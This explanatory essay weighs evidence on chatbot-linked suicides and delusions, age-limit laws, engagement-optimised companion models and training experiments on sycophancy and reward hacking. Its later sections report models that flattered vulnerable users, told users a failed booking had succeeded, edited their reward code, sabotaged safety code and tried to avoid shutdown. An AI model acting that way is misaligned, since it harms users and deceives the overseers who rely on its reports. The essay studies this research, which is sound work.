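California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. It requires chatbot companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. For children it adds reminders that they are talking to an AI, a suggested break every three hours and a ban on sexual conduct. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in other harmful conversations. He thought it might stop children from using AI altogether. That worry was reasonable, since nobody can ensure that a language model will never produce a certain kind of reply. A company's safest course would have been to shut minors out.

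Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals, and set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. It would also require all chatbots to verify their users' ages, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026).

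The House passed a package of children's online safety measures by a wide margin on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced its own set, including a CHATBOT Act and a Youth AI Privacy Act. Several senators had called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), written for a technology-policy think tank.

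An age limit that applied only to companion services would not have covered Lacey, the one minor among the seven, or Raine, because both used a general assistant rather than a companion character. The GUARD Act as introduced was much broader, covering any chatbot whose replies are not "fully predetermined by the developer", including homework tutors. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state laws.

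### Arguments for and against the limits

The Raines' lawyers stress teenagers' weak impulse control and their trouble recognising manipulation, and the law already restricts what companies may sell to children for similar reasons. Habib's father accepts that AI will help cure cancer and raise productivity, but says none of this happens in a chat with a 15-year-old. If children lose little from a ban, it can be worthwhile without preventing many deaths.

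People disagree about how much young people lose under age limits. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, cites a survey in which 70% of teenagers had used generative AI, and argues that a general ban would cut them off from a way to learn and express themselves. Most young people who ask chatbots for mental-health advice rate it helpful. That doesn't prove the advice is good, but it suggests a ban would take away something many of them value.

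Age limits have some legal footing in the United States. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check visitors' ages. Public Knowledge thinks similar limits on erotic chatbots would probably survive a challenge, but notes that free-speech law treats general conversation differently. Courts may therefore accept age limits on sexual roleplay more readily than limits on the general conversations at issue in most of the ChatGPT suits.

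The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, argues that age limits "exist everywhere and really work nowhere". Children lie about their age, open new accounts, or wear their parents down. When Britain's Online Safety Act introduced age checks, downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose sharply, and Leicht cites evidence that minors drove much of the increase. Children might also move to smaller chatbots with fewer safeguards. He argues by analogy with pornography, gambling and social media, and "work nowhere" is too strong, because an imperfect check can still delay some children and alert some parents. The analogy may also understate how well a check would work for chatbots, since a teenager who has confided in one account for months has more to lose by starting again than a teenager looking for a video.

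Leicht is more persuasive about incentives. He expects that once a law sets an age limit, companies will answer every death by pointing to the child who lied about their age or the parent who gave in. OpenAI has already argued that Raine broke its terms of use. Leicht also thinks a separate children's version would receive less care than the main product but reassure parents more. Public Knowledge disagrees and calls a restricted model for minors a prudent compromise that is better than keeping them off chatbots entirely. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens support Leicht on this point, at least for the first version.

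An age limit can also lead to looser rules for adults. After Raine's death, OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive for everyone. On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that the company had new tools for handling mental-health problems and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", with erotica available to adults behind an age check. The Observer reports that OpenAI's wellbeing council opposed the erotica plan, which the company later shelved. Public Knowledge raises a similar concern about the GUARD Act, which it says would let companies operate freely as long as they kept children out. Six of the seven new suits filed three weeks after Altman's announcement concerned adults.

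These objections are much stronger against age limits as a sufficient remedy than against the product-safety view as a whole. The Center for Humane Technology treats the adult cases as evidence of bad design and supports the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let harmed users of any age sue developers under product liability law. The alignment view also predicts adult victims, so the victims' ages can't show which view is right. Leicht combines the two views. He doubts that current systems are especially good at implanting delusions, but expects more persuasive ones to raise the same problem for everybody. He worries that a narrow fix for children would remove the political pressure to deal with it.

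### What lawsuits cannot show

One minor in seven doesn't mean that minors are safer than adults, because far more adults may be using ChatGPT. The comparison that matters is:

relative risk to minors = (minor victims / adult victims) ÷ (minor users / adult users).

In the seven suits, the first ratio is 1/6, or one minor to six adults. If minors were 20% of users, their risk would be 0.67 times that of adults. If they were 5%, it would be about 3.2 times. So most victims can be adults even when each child faces three times an adult's risk, which would be a good reason to give children extra protection. Seven cases is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of victims who are minors would run from under 1% to 58%.

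The cases are not a random sample. Families have to suspect the chatbot, find the transcripts and reach a lawyer. Lacey had deleted most of his conversations, and his family found one of the few that were left. ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot, so it would attract the most suits even if it were no worse than the others. The lawyers' choice of clients affects the sample too, though it is hard to tell in which direction. The Social Media Victims Law Center was set up in response to harm to young people, so it might attract young clients. But plaintiffs aged 17 to 48 help lawyers argue that the product is dangerous for everyone.

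The histories also come from one side, and they don't always agree. In their release, the lawyers state that all seven began with ordinary tasks, but they also say Enneking turned to ChatGPT because of anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The Center for Humane Technology says he started with questions about sports. The order matters because someone who was already suicidal might have died even without the chatbot. Fortune summarised the suits as claiming harm to people with no earlier mental health problems. That may be right for Brooks, whose lawyers describe a steady job and no history of mental illness, but it does not fit Enneking.

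Even complete histories would have to be compared with the base rate of suicide. Lawyers petitioning to group the suits together put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million, in a petition that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). About 14 Americans in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT users died at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, about 9,500 would still die by suicide each year, many with recent conversations on their phones. A few dozen lawsuits could arise whether the chatbot raises this number or lowers it. To find out, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, or compare the same population before and after a change in the model.

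Pollak, the neuropsychiatrist, thinks the clearest evidence so far that companies can shape users' beliefs comes from spring 2025, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering. After OpenAI changed the model, fewer users seemed to grow attached to it, and the most extreme effects appeared to ease. This before-and-after comparison is closer to an experiment than any lawsuit is, but it is based on impressions rather than counts.

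Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs as Astral Codex Ten, tried to count. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* he asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to answer. He got 4,156 responses. The main question was whether anyone close to the reader, meaning themselves, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander assumed that this made about 150 people per reader:

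4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, among whom readers reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000.

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To test the method, he asked the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The survey gave 0.3% for twins (the true figure is 0.4%) and 1.2% for Michaels (the true figure is 1.3%).

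The check suggests that 150 is roughly the right number of people, but it covers only part of the problem. Friends may hide a breakdown, unlike their names, and readers had to judge for themselves whether AI was to blame. Alexander's readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people. He offers the result only as an order of magnitude, but that is still informative. A rate of 1 in 10,000 Americans would be about 34,000 people a year, while The Human Line had collected 376 cases from all countries by April 2026. The known cases are probably a very small part of the total, and the most dramatic part. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users is higher than Alexander's because it counts anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause.

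Readers described 66 cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify. Six did not look like psychosis at all, such as people who treated the chatbot as a romantic partner. The other 60 divided as follows:

| What readers reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No psychosis before, but major risk factors such as certain drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
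| No known risk factors, and now odd beliefs but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and now fully psychotic | 6 |

Counting only the last row, Alexander puts the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year, based on six people and what their friends happened to know about them. His explanation is that the chatbot takes the place of other people. Friends would normally laugh at a strange idea or change the subject, but the chatbot repeats it in a slightly stronger form, and the idea grows as the conversation continues. Someone with a tendency towards mania may then stop sleeping, which makes the delusions worse.

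In 38 of the 60 cases, the person already had a psychotic illness or an obvious risk factor. For delusions, psychiatric history seems to predict danger better than age does. No company could ask for that history at sign-up, and many people at risk don't know they are, so protecting them depends on how the chatbot responds when signs appear in conversation.

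## What comparisons of small companion models and large assistants show

How a chatbot responds to signs of a crisis may depend on the model behind it. The product-safety and alignment views differ on whether to expect failures to become rare in larger models. Engineers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, or weights.

### A death on the Chai app

In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre, a father who had become very anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from his family and friends. For six weeks he had confided in Eliza, a bot on the companion app Chai. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) recounts that Eliza sent him messages expressing love and jealousy, told him his wife and children were dead, and encouraged him to kill himself. His widow believes he would still be alive without the bot. The story depends on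 her account and the messages she gave the newspaper, so it is as one-sided as the histories in the American lawsuits.

Chai built its model on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. After hearing of the death, the company added a helpline message beneath conversations that seemed unsafe. Vice reporters then tried the app and could still get harmful material about suicide by asking for it.

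### How companies train companion models

Chai's engineers published their method in March 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, first trained GPT-J further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then trained a small reward model on up to 50 million partial conversations from the app. They did not pay people to rate the replies. Instead they labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the most successful version:

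label = 1 if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask for a different reply, and 0 otherwise.

For every turn, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. This selection could change what users saw even though the chatbot's weights stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten is a declaration of love and that the reward model always prefers it. The user would then get a declaration of love 10% of the time with one candidate, 34% with four (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% with sixteen. When Chai tried sixteen candidates, conversations became about 14% longer than with four, but it kept to four because extra candidates cost money and slow the app down.

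In a 30-day trial on new users, the share still coming back at the end was 30.3% higher with selection than without it. The engineers tracked conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention, none of which measures whether the user is better off. A man who writes to a bot all night because he is in despair would count as a success by these measures. Pierre's bot may or may not have used this system, but Rialan's remark suggests that Chai had the same goal.

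Together, small models can also hold people's attention better than a much larger one. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters take random turns within the same conversation. Each model alone engaged Chai's users less than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters, but the mixture engaged them more than GPT-3.5 did and brought more of them back. Chai had tuned the small models for its own users, so the result applies to Chai rather than to small models in general.

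In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, William Beauchamp, Chai's other founder, recalls that nobody wanted his early news and recipe bots. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He noticed that people love compliments and get them more easily from an AI than from a human. By the time of the interview, Chai was testing at least 100 models a week on users and ranking them by user ratings.

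Meta has done something similar with larger models and more safeguards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, as in standard RLHF but with "engaging" in place of "helpful". Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The best result was a 19.4% rise in how much users engaged with the characters.

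Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, an unusually high rate, yet people who used it engaged 2.9% less. The engineers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now try to keep that rate below 65%. This is reward hacking in a companion product, and it happened even though Meta was watching for it. Meta also ran safety filters and adversarial tests before each release, but it counted a "preachy" tone as a failure, which could discourage a model from warning people.

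Other companies have disclosed less. Nie and colleagues call the development of conversational models "largely opaque" just after naming Character.AI and Replika. Ellis (2025) reports in *Character.AI's Kaiju* that Character.AI has built a family of models in three sizes, the smallest with 13 billion parameters. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes the models as designed to converse engagingly and run efficiently. These details do not settle which model Sewell Setzer was using when he died. Character.AI's later use of Llama also makes it harder to separate companion models from those of the leading companies. More information is available about how Replika behaved than about how its makers trained it. Vice reports that it sent sexual messages to users who had said they weren't interested. When Replika then limited erotic roleplay, some users who had come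 to depend on it had mental health crises.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

To find out whether large assistants produce messages like Eliza's, a team led from Stanford University collected chat logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). The team obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users, some through a survey and others through The Human Line. The model is unknown for nine users. Among the rest, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the evidence is mainly about a leading assistant.

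The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Each code has a definition and examples of what does and does not count. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three previous messages as context. A score above a set threshold counted as a match.

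More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Pierre received the same kinds of messages from a model with 6 billion parameters.

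Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. A reward model like Chai's, trained on whether people keep writing, would probably score such messages highly. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, so its romantic messages may also come from training on approval. But the logs show only a correlation between romantic messages and longer conversations. Someone already attached to a chatbot will both write more and write more romantically.

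Two researchers checked by hand every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 with suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. In the 82 cases of violent thoughts, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third in one passage and 17% in another.

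Gemini's other labels are less reliable. In a check of 560 messages, human raters agreed with 183 of its 299 reported matches (61%), so many of the rates above are probably too high. The team also left out logs with no sign of delusion, so there is no comparison group of ordinary users. The logs can show what delusional conversations look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common those conversations are.

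### Replaying the conversations with other models

Nineteen logs, mostly from one model, cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the user. In August 2026, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, gave the same conversations to 16 different models. They took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users. At each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers did not put that reply into the conversation, so the next test again used what the original chatbot had written. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply matched one of 16 codes from the earlier study. The score for a code is simple:

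rate = number of replies that match the code / number of replies judged.

Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.4 Mini produced delusional content, such as claims of sentience or endorsements of a false belief, in 11.2% of replies, compared with 15.6% for the full GPT-5.4 and 18.0% for the even smaller Nano. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1% of replies, compared with 56.0% for the smaller Flash-Lite. In one conversation, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me".

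Newer models were not steadily better either. In OpenAI's line, the rate of delusional content rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. For GPT-5.4, it lowered the rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The reasoning of a large Qwen model from Alibaba suggests why. When a user planned to travel the world telling people about the AI's awakening, the model classified the exchange as roleplay and stayed in character.

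GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the normal amount of context and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Part of this increase could be imitation, since the added messages contain more of the original chatbot's bad replies. But after the researchers adjusted for that, each extra 100 messages still raised delusional content by about four points and cut discouragement of harm by about four. This fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether small models deteriorate faster.

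The replays probably understate what happens in real use. When GPT-4o answered the old messages again, 50.3% of its replies had delusional content, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers had picked the worst passages, and a new reply to the same messages will usually be better. The replays also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions. But they could also make a model look worse, because it has to continue from strange replies it might never have written. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what users will see. The newest models in the comparison date from spring 2026.

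### Flattery and failure to protect

Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, provides the clearest result for the argument about size. It had the lowest sycophancy rate of any model, 9.9%, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of replies, against 63.2% for GPT-5.4. The table shows some of the codes behind these totals.

| Share of replies that… | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.4 |
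|---|---|---|---|
| were sycophantic (all five codes) | 9.9% | about 21% | about 21% |
| praised or encouraged the user | 31.1% | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| claimed grand significance | 10.5% | 23.6% | 6.7% |
| endorsed a delusion | 9.0% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| discouraged harm (both codes) | 5.0% | 13.2% | 63.2% |
| discouraged self-harm | 5.7% | 16.6% | 70.0% |

Flattery and failure to protect are separate failures. Qwen3.5-9B scored low on nearly every behaviour, good or bad. It complimented users, declared love and gave warnings less often, and it almost never helped anyone plan harm. A user like Pierre could talk to a chatbot that never flattered him but also never tried to stop him. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 are clearer evidence, because they had about the same sycophancy rate but differed by 50 points in how often they discouraged harm.

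The sycophancy total includes harmless praise, such as congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety. GPT-5.4 had twice the total of Qwen3.5-9B but did better on the codes that matter most for delusions. A company that tried to lower the total could end up with a colder chatbot that was no safer.

A developer's work on a model after pretraining seems to matter much more than the model's size for protecting users. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, discouraged self-harm in 63.4% of replies, while a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters did so in fewer than 18%.

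The harm codes come from only four to six people each. The researchers judged the reply to every message in a passage, including messages that may not have called for a warning, so 63.2% should not be read as a mark out of 100. The original chatbots scored only 25.0% on passages chosen because they had discouraged harm at some point. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5.4, which could bias the scores in GPT-5.4's favour. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o stayed above 37 points whichever participant the researchers removed, so it does not depend on one person's conversations.

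### What the small-model cases add

Pierre's death suggests that a chatbot needs very little capability to do this kind of harm. Such a failure can persist as models become more capable, so these cases may be relevant to advanced systems, though a supporter of the product-safety view could conclude otherwise. They are not evidence about whether an agent would deceive its operators or seek power, since Eliza could do neither in any serious way. Grok 4.20, from xAI, helped users with violent plans in 14.9% of the relevant replies, about as often as the original chatbots and far more often than Qwen3.5-9B (1.8%). GPT-5.4 shows that a leading developer can greatly reduce these rates, but the developer did not do so by making the model bigger.

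Proponents of the alignment view can argue that the common cause is training on approval or engagement, whatever the size of the model. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all used people's reactions to decide which replies to favour, so on this view the small-model cases add to the evidence. Such training would explain why a 6-billion-parameter companion and GPT-4o both told users that they loved them. But those messages could have other sources. Chai had trained its model on novels, which often feature jealous lovers, and companion characters are instructed to be affectionate. GPT-4 Turbo was also trained on human ratings, through RLHF, yet it produced much less delusional content than GPT-4o. So how badly a model trained this way behaves depends on what the raters reward and what else the developer trains for.

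One could also treat the small-model cases as ordinary negligence and count only failures of the leading assistants as evidence about alignment. Chai optimised for attachment and added its helpline message after a death. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, said in a16z's *Universally Accessible Intelligence* that he wanted to push the technology ahead immediately, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He compared the standard for an AI friend to that for a comic book. A company that wants users to bond with its model, and succeeds, has not failed to align the model in that respect, though neither company wanted its users to die.

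Setting these cases aside would weaken the alignment view only slightly, because most of the logs came from GPT-4o and most of the lawsuits so far concern ChatGPT. It would also be hard to do consistently, because Meta, a leading developer, trained companions for engagement, and OpenAI's decision to keep selling GPT-4o after it knew about the sycophancy looks like negligence too. Negligence can explain why a company released a faulty model, but not what caused the fault.

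The shared-cause explanation fits the comparisons best, but none of them proves it, because the models differ in their data, instructions and training all at once. Chai came closest to a controlled test when it gave random groups of users the same chatbot with or without the reward model, which selected engaging replies. Users talked longer with the version that had the reward model, but Chai did not check whether its replies were more flattering, more possessive or less likely to direct someone to help.

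## What training experiments show about flattery and reward hacking

Several research teams have since run the kind of test that Chai left out, changing what training rewards and then examining how the model treats people or tasks. Their experiments bear on two claims. The first is that flattering a distressed user and cheating on a programming task are similar in form, because in both cases the model scores well on an imperfect measure of what its developers want. The second is that they share a cause, so training a model into one failure makes the other more likely. The alignment view depends mostly on the shared cause. If the failures are only similar in form, a company could have a serious problem with flattery and no problem with its agents.

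### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company unintentionally trained GPT-4o to flatter users. For each update, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

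The April update added a signal built from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial may have missed the problem partly because it relied in part on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training signal also rewarded, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would also do well in the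 trial.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted on its developer forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can accidentally train a model to flatter users, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal.

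### How a modest weight on approval changes a model

A small example shows how the shift could happen. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped their medication and that their family is against them. The model can give an honest reply that expresses concern, or a validating one that praises their courage. Training combines two signals, with a weight w on approval:

total score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval.

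The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Validating | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The validating reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.25, even though the main signal still has most of the weight. Raising w also lowers the main signal's weight, 1 − w, so adding a new signal can weaken an old one that hasn't itself changed.

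The gap of 0.04 looks too small to matter, but training can amplify it. Recall that RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. If that distance is the usual one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best solution multiplies the starting odds of the validating reply by

e^((validating score − honest score) / β).

Suppose the starting model gives the validating reply 10% of the time and β is 0.02. Training lowers that share to 1.5% at w = 0.2 and raises it to 45% at w = 0.3. With a larger β, the change would be more gradual.

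Better raters would also help. If the main signal scored the honest reply 0.9 and the validating one 0.4, the validating reply would win only when w, the weight on approval, passed about 0.45. OpenAI could therefore reduce flattery by cutting that weight or improving the main signal, without knowing what is going on inside the model.

### The shared form

The same arithmetic applies to a programming task. If a program scores the model only on whether the tests pass, rewriting the tests so that they pass scores 1 and honestly reporting failure scores 0. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, with passing tests, which stand in for working code. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but few people on either side would dispute the comparison.

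*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes four training environments with different loopholes. One let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

This evidence is strong partly because the claim it supports is modest. A call centre that pays staff for each call they close will get short calls, but nobody would conclude from this that the staff would also falsify the accounts. Similarly, a supporter of the product-safety view can accept that approval and test scores are both flawed measures, tell companies to use better ones, and still deny that flattery is evidence about AI agents.

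### Training a model on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of approval, which OpenAI's account could not do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost every case. Simulated users, played by other language models, rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

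The experiments used four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. In the second, users asked about politics. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky. In the fourth, the chatbot had to book a trip with a software tool that returned an error the user could not see.

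Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use, and the political one agreed with extreme opinions. The chatbot that talked with undecided users left out the drawbacks of the risky choice. The booking chatbot told users their trip was booked when the tool had failed, or tried to talk them out of travelling.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only a small share gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to pick out those users and encourage them, while it treated everyone else properly. The average it was maximising explains why:

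average score = 0.02 × score with susceptible users + 0.98 × score with everyone else.

A model that encouraged everybody would lose more reward from other users than it gained from susceptible ones, but a model that can tell them apart can encourage only the susceptible users and avoid that loss. Being rare therefore does little to protect susceptible people if something in the conversation reveals who they are. In the experiment, the text about each susceptible user hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

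Two attempts to fix the models went badly. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often nudged users out of travelling, which is harder to detect. The harmful models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A model that misbehaves with one user in fifty will pass a test that averages over ordinary questions, which makes OpenAI's good results before the April launch less surprising.

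No real people took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward harmful replies. They argue that this matters little if some real users rate the same way, which is plausible. Larger models, up to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, behaved similarly, but all of these models are small by current standards.

The booking result bears most directly on agents. A model with a tool failed at its task but reported success, because this pleased a user who could not see the failure. Approval alone can therefore teach an agent to misreport its work as well as to adopt a flattering tone. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in the others, which is some evidence of a shared cause. But every setting rewarded user approval, so they did not test whether the behaviour carries over to tasks scored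 by automated tests.

### Does one failure spread to the other?

In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the early tasks, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in a setting it had not been trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, and it sometimes did. Training the model not to game the early tasks made this less common but did not eliminate it.

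This is the most direct evidence for the alignment view, because the sequence starts with flattery and ends with tampering. But it is weak evidence, since Williams and colleagues note that the tasks were carefully designed and the worst behaviour was very rare. The model also earned rewards for altering checklists, so nobody can attribute the tampering to political flattery alone.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem to satisfy a crude scoring rule. The models then cheated in new settings. GPT-4.1 also gave users dangerous advice, tried to avoid being shut down and described wanting to rule over people, none of which appeared in the examples. The models imitated written examples of cheating rather than discovering for themselves that cheating is rewarded.

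Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from November 2025. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways, sabotaging code meant for safety research and cooperating with malicious requests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misconduct, though the model still cheated. What a model learns from cheating therefore depends on how the surrounding text presents it. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2026 that learned cheating had again led to worse behaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато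 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct their model with ordinary RLHF on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Both camps can cite this result. A failure in one setting can persist after training corrects the model's behaviour in another, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of such fixes in general. But because a model can behave differently in chat and in agentic tasks, how a chatbot treats a distressed user may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves as a programmer.

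None of these three teams trained a model to cheat on code and then measured how it answered a user in crisis. There is good evidence that training a model to cheat leads to other bad behavior, but so far that behavior has been sabotage, bad advice and talk of power, not the slow validation seen in the crisis cases.

### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

A model that cheats might have learned a collection of tricks, or it might have learned a more general habit, such as working out what the grader will reward and supplying it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the general habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if, for example, it considers faking its test results, concludes that a grader would notice, and therefore writes honest code. Reward-seeking would be a clear shared cause of flattery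 and reward hacking, since it would lead a model to flatter when a person does the scoring and to game the tests when a program does.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the habit in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Asking the model directly would not work, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test. Instead they trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate them. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader likes, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader. The size of the effect is

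gap = logit(rate of the style when the grader likes it and users do not) − logit(rate when users like it and the grader does not),

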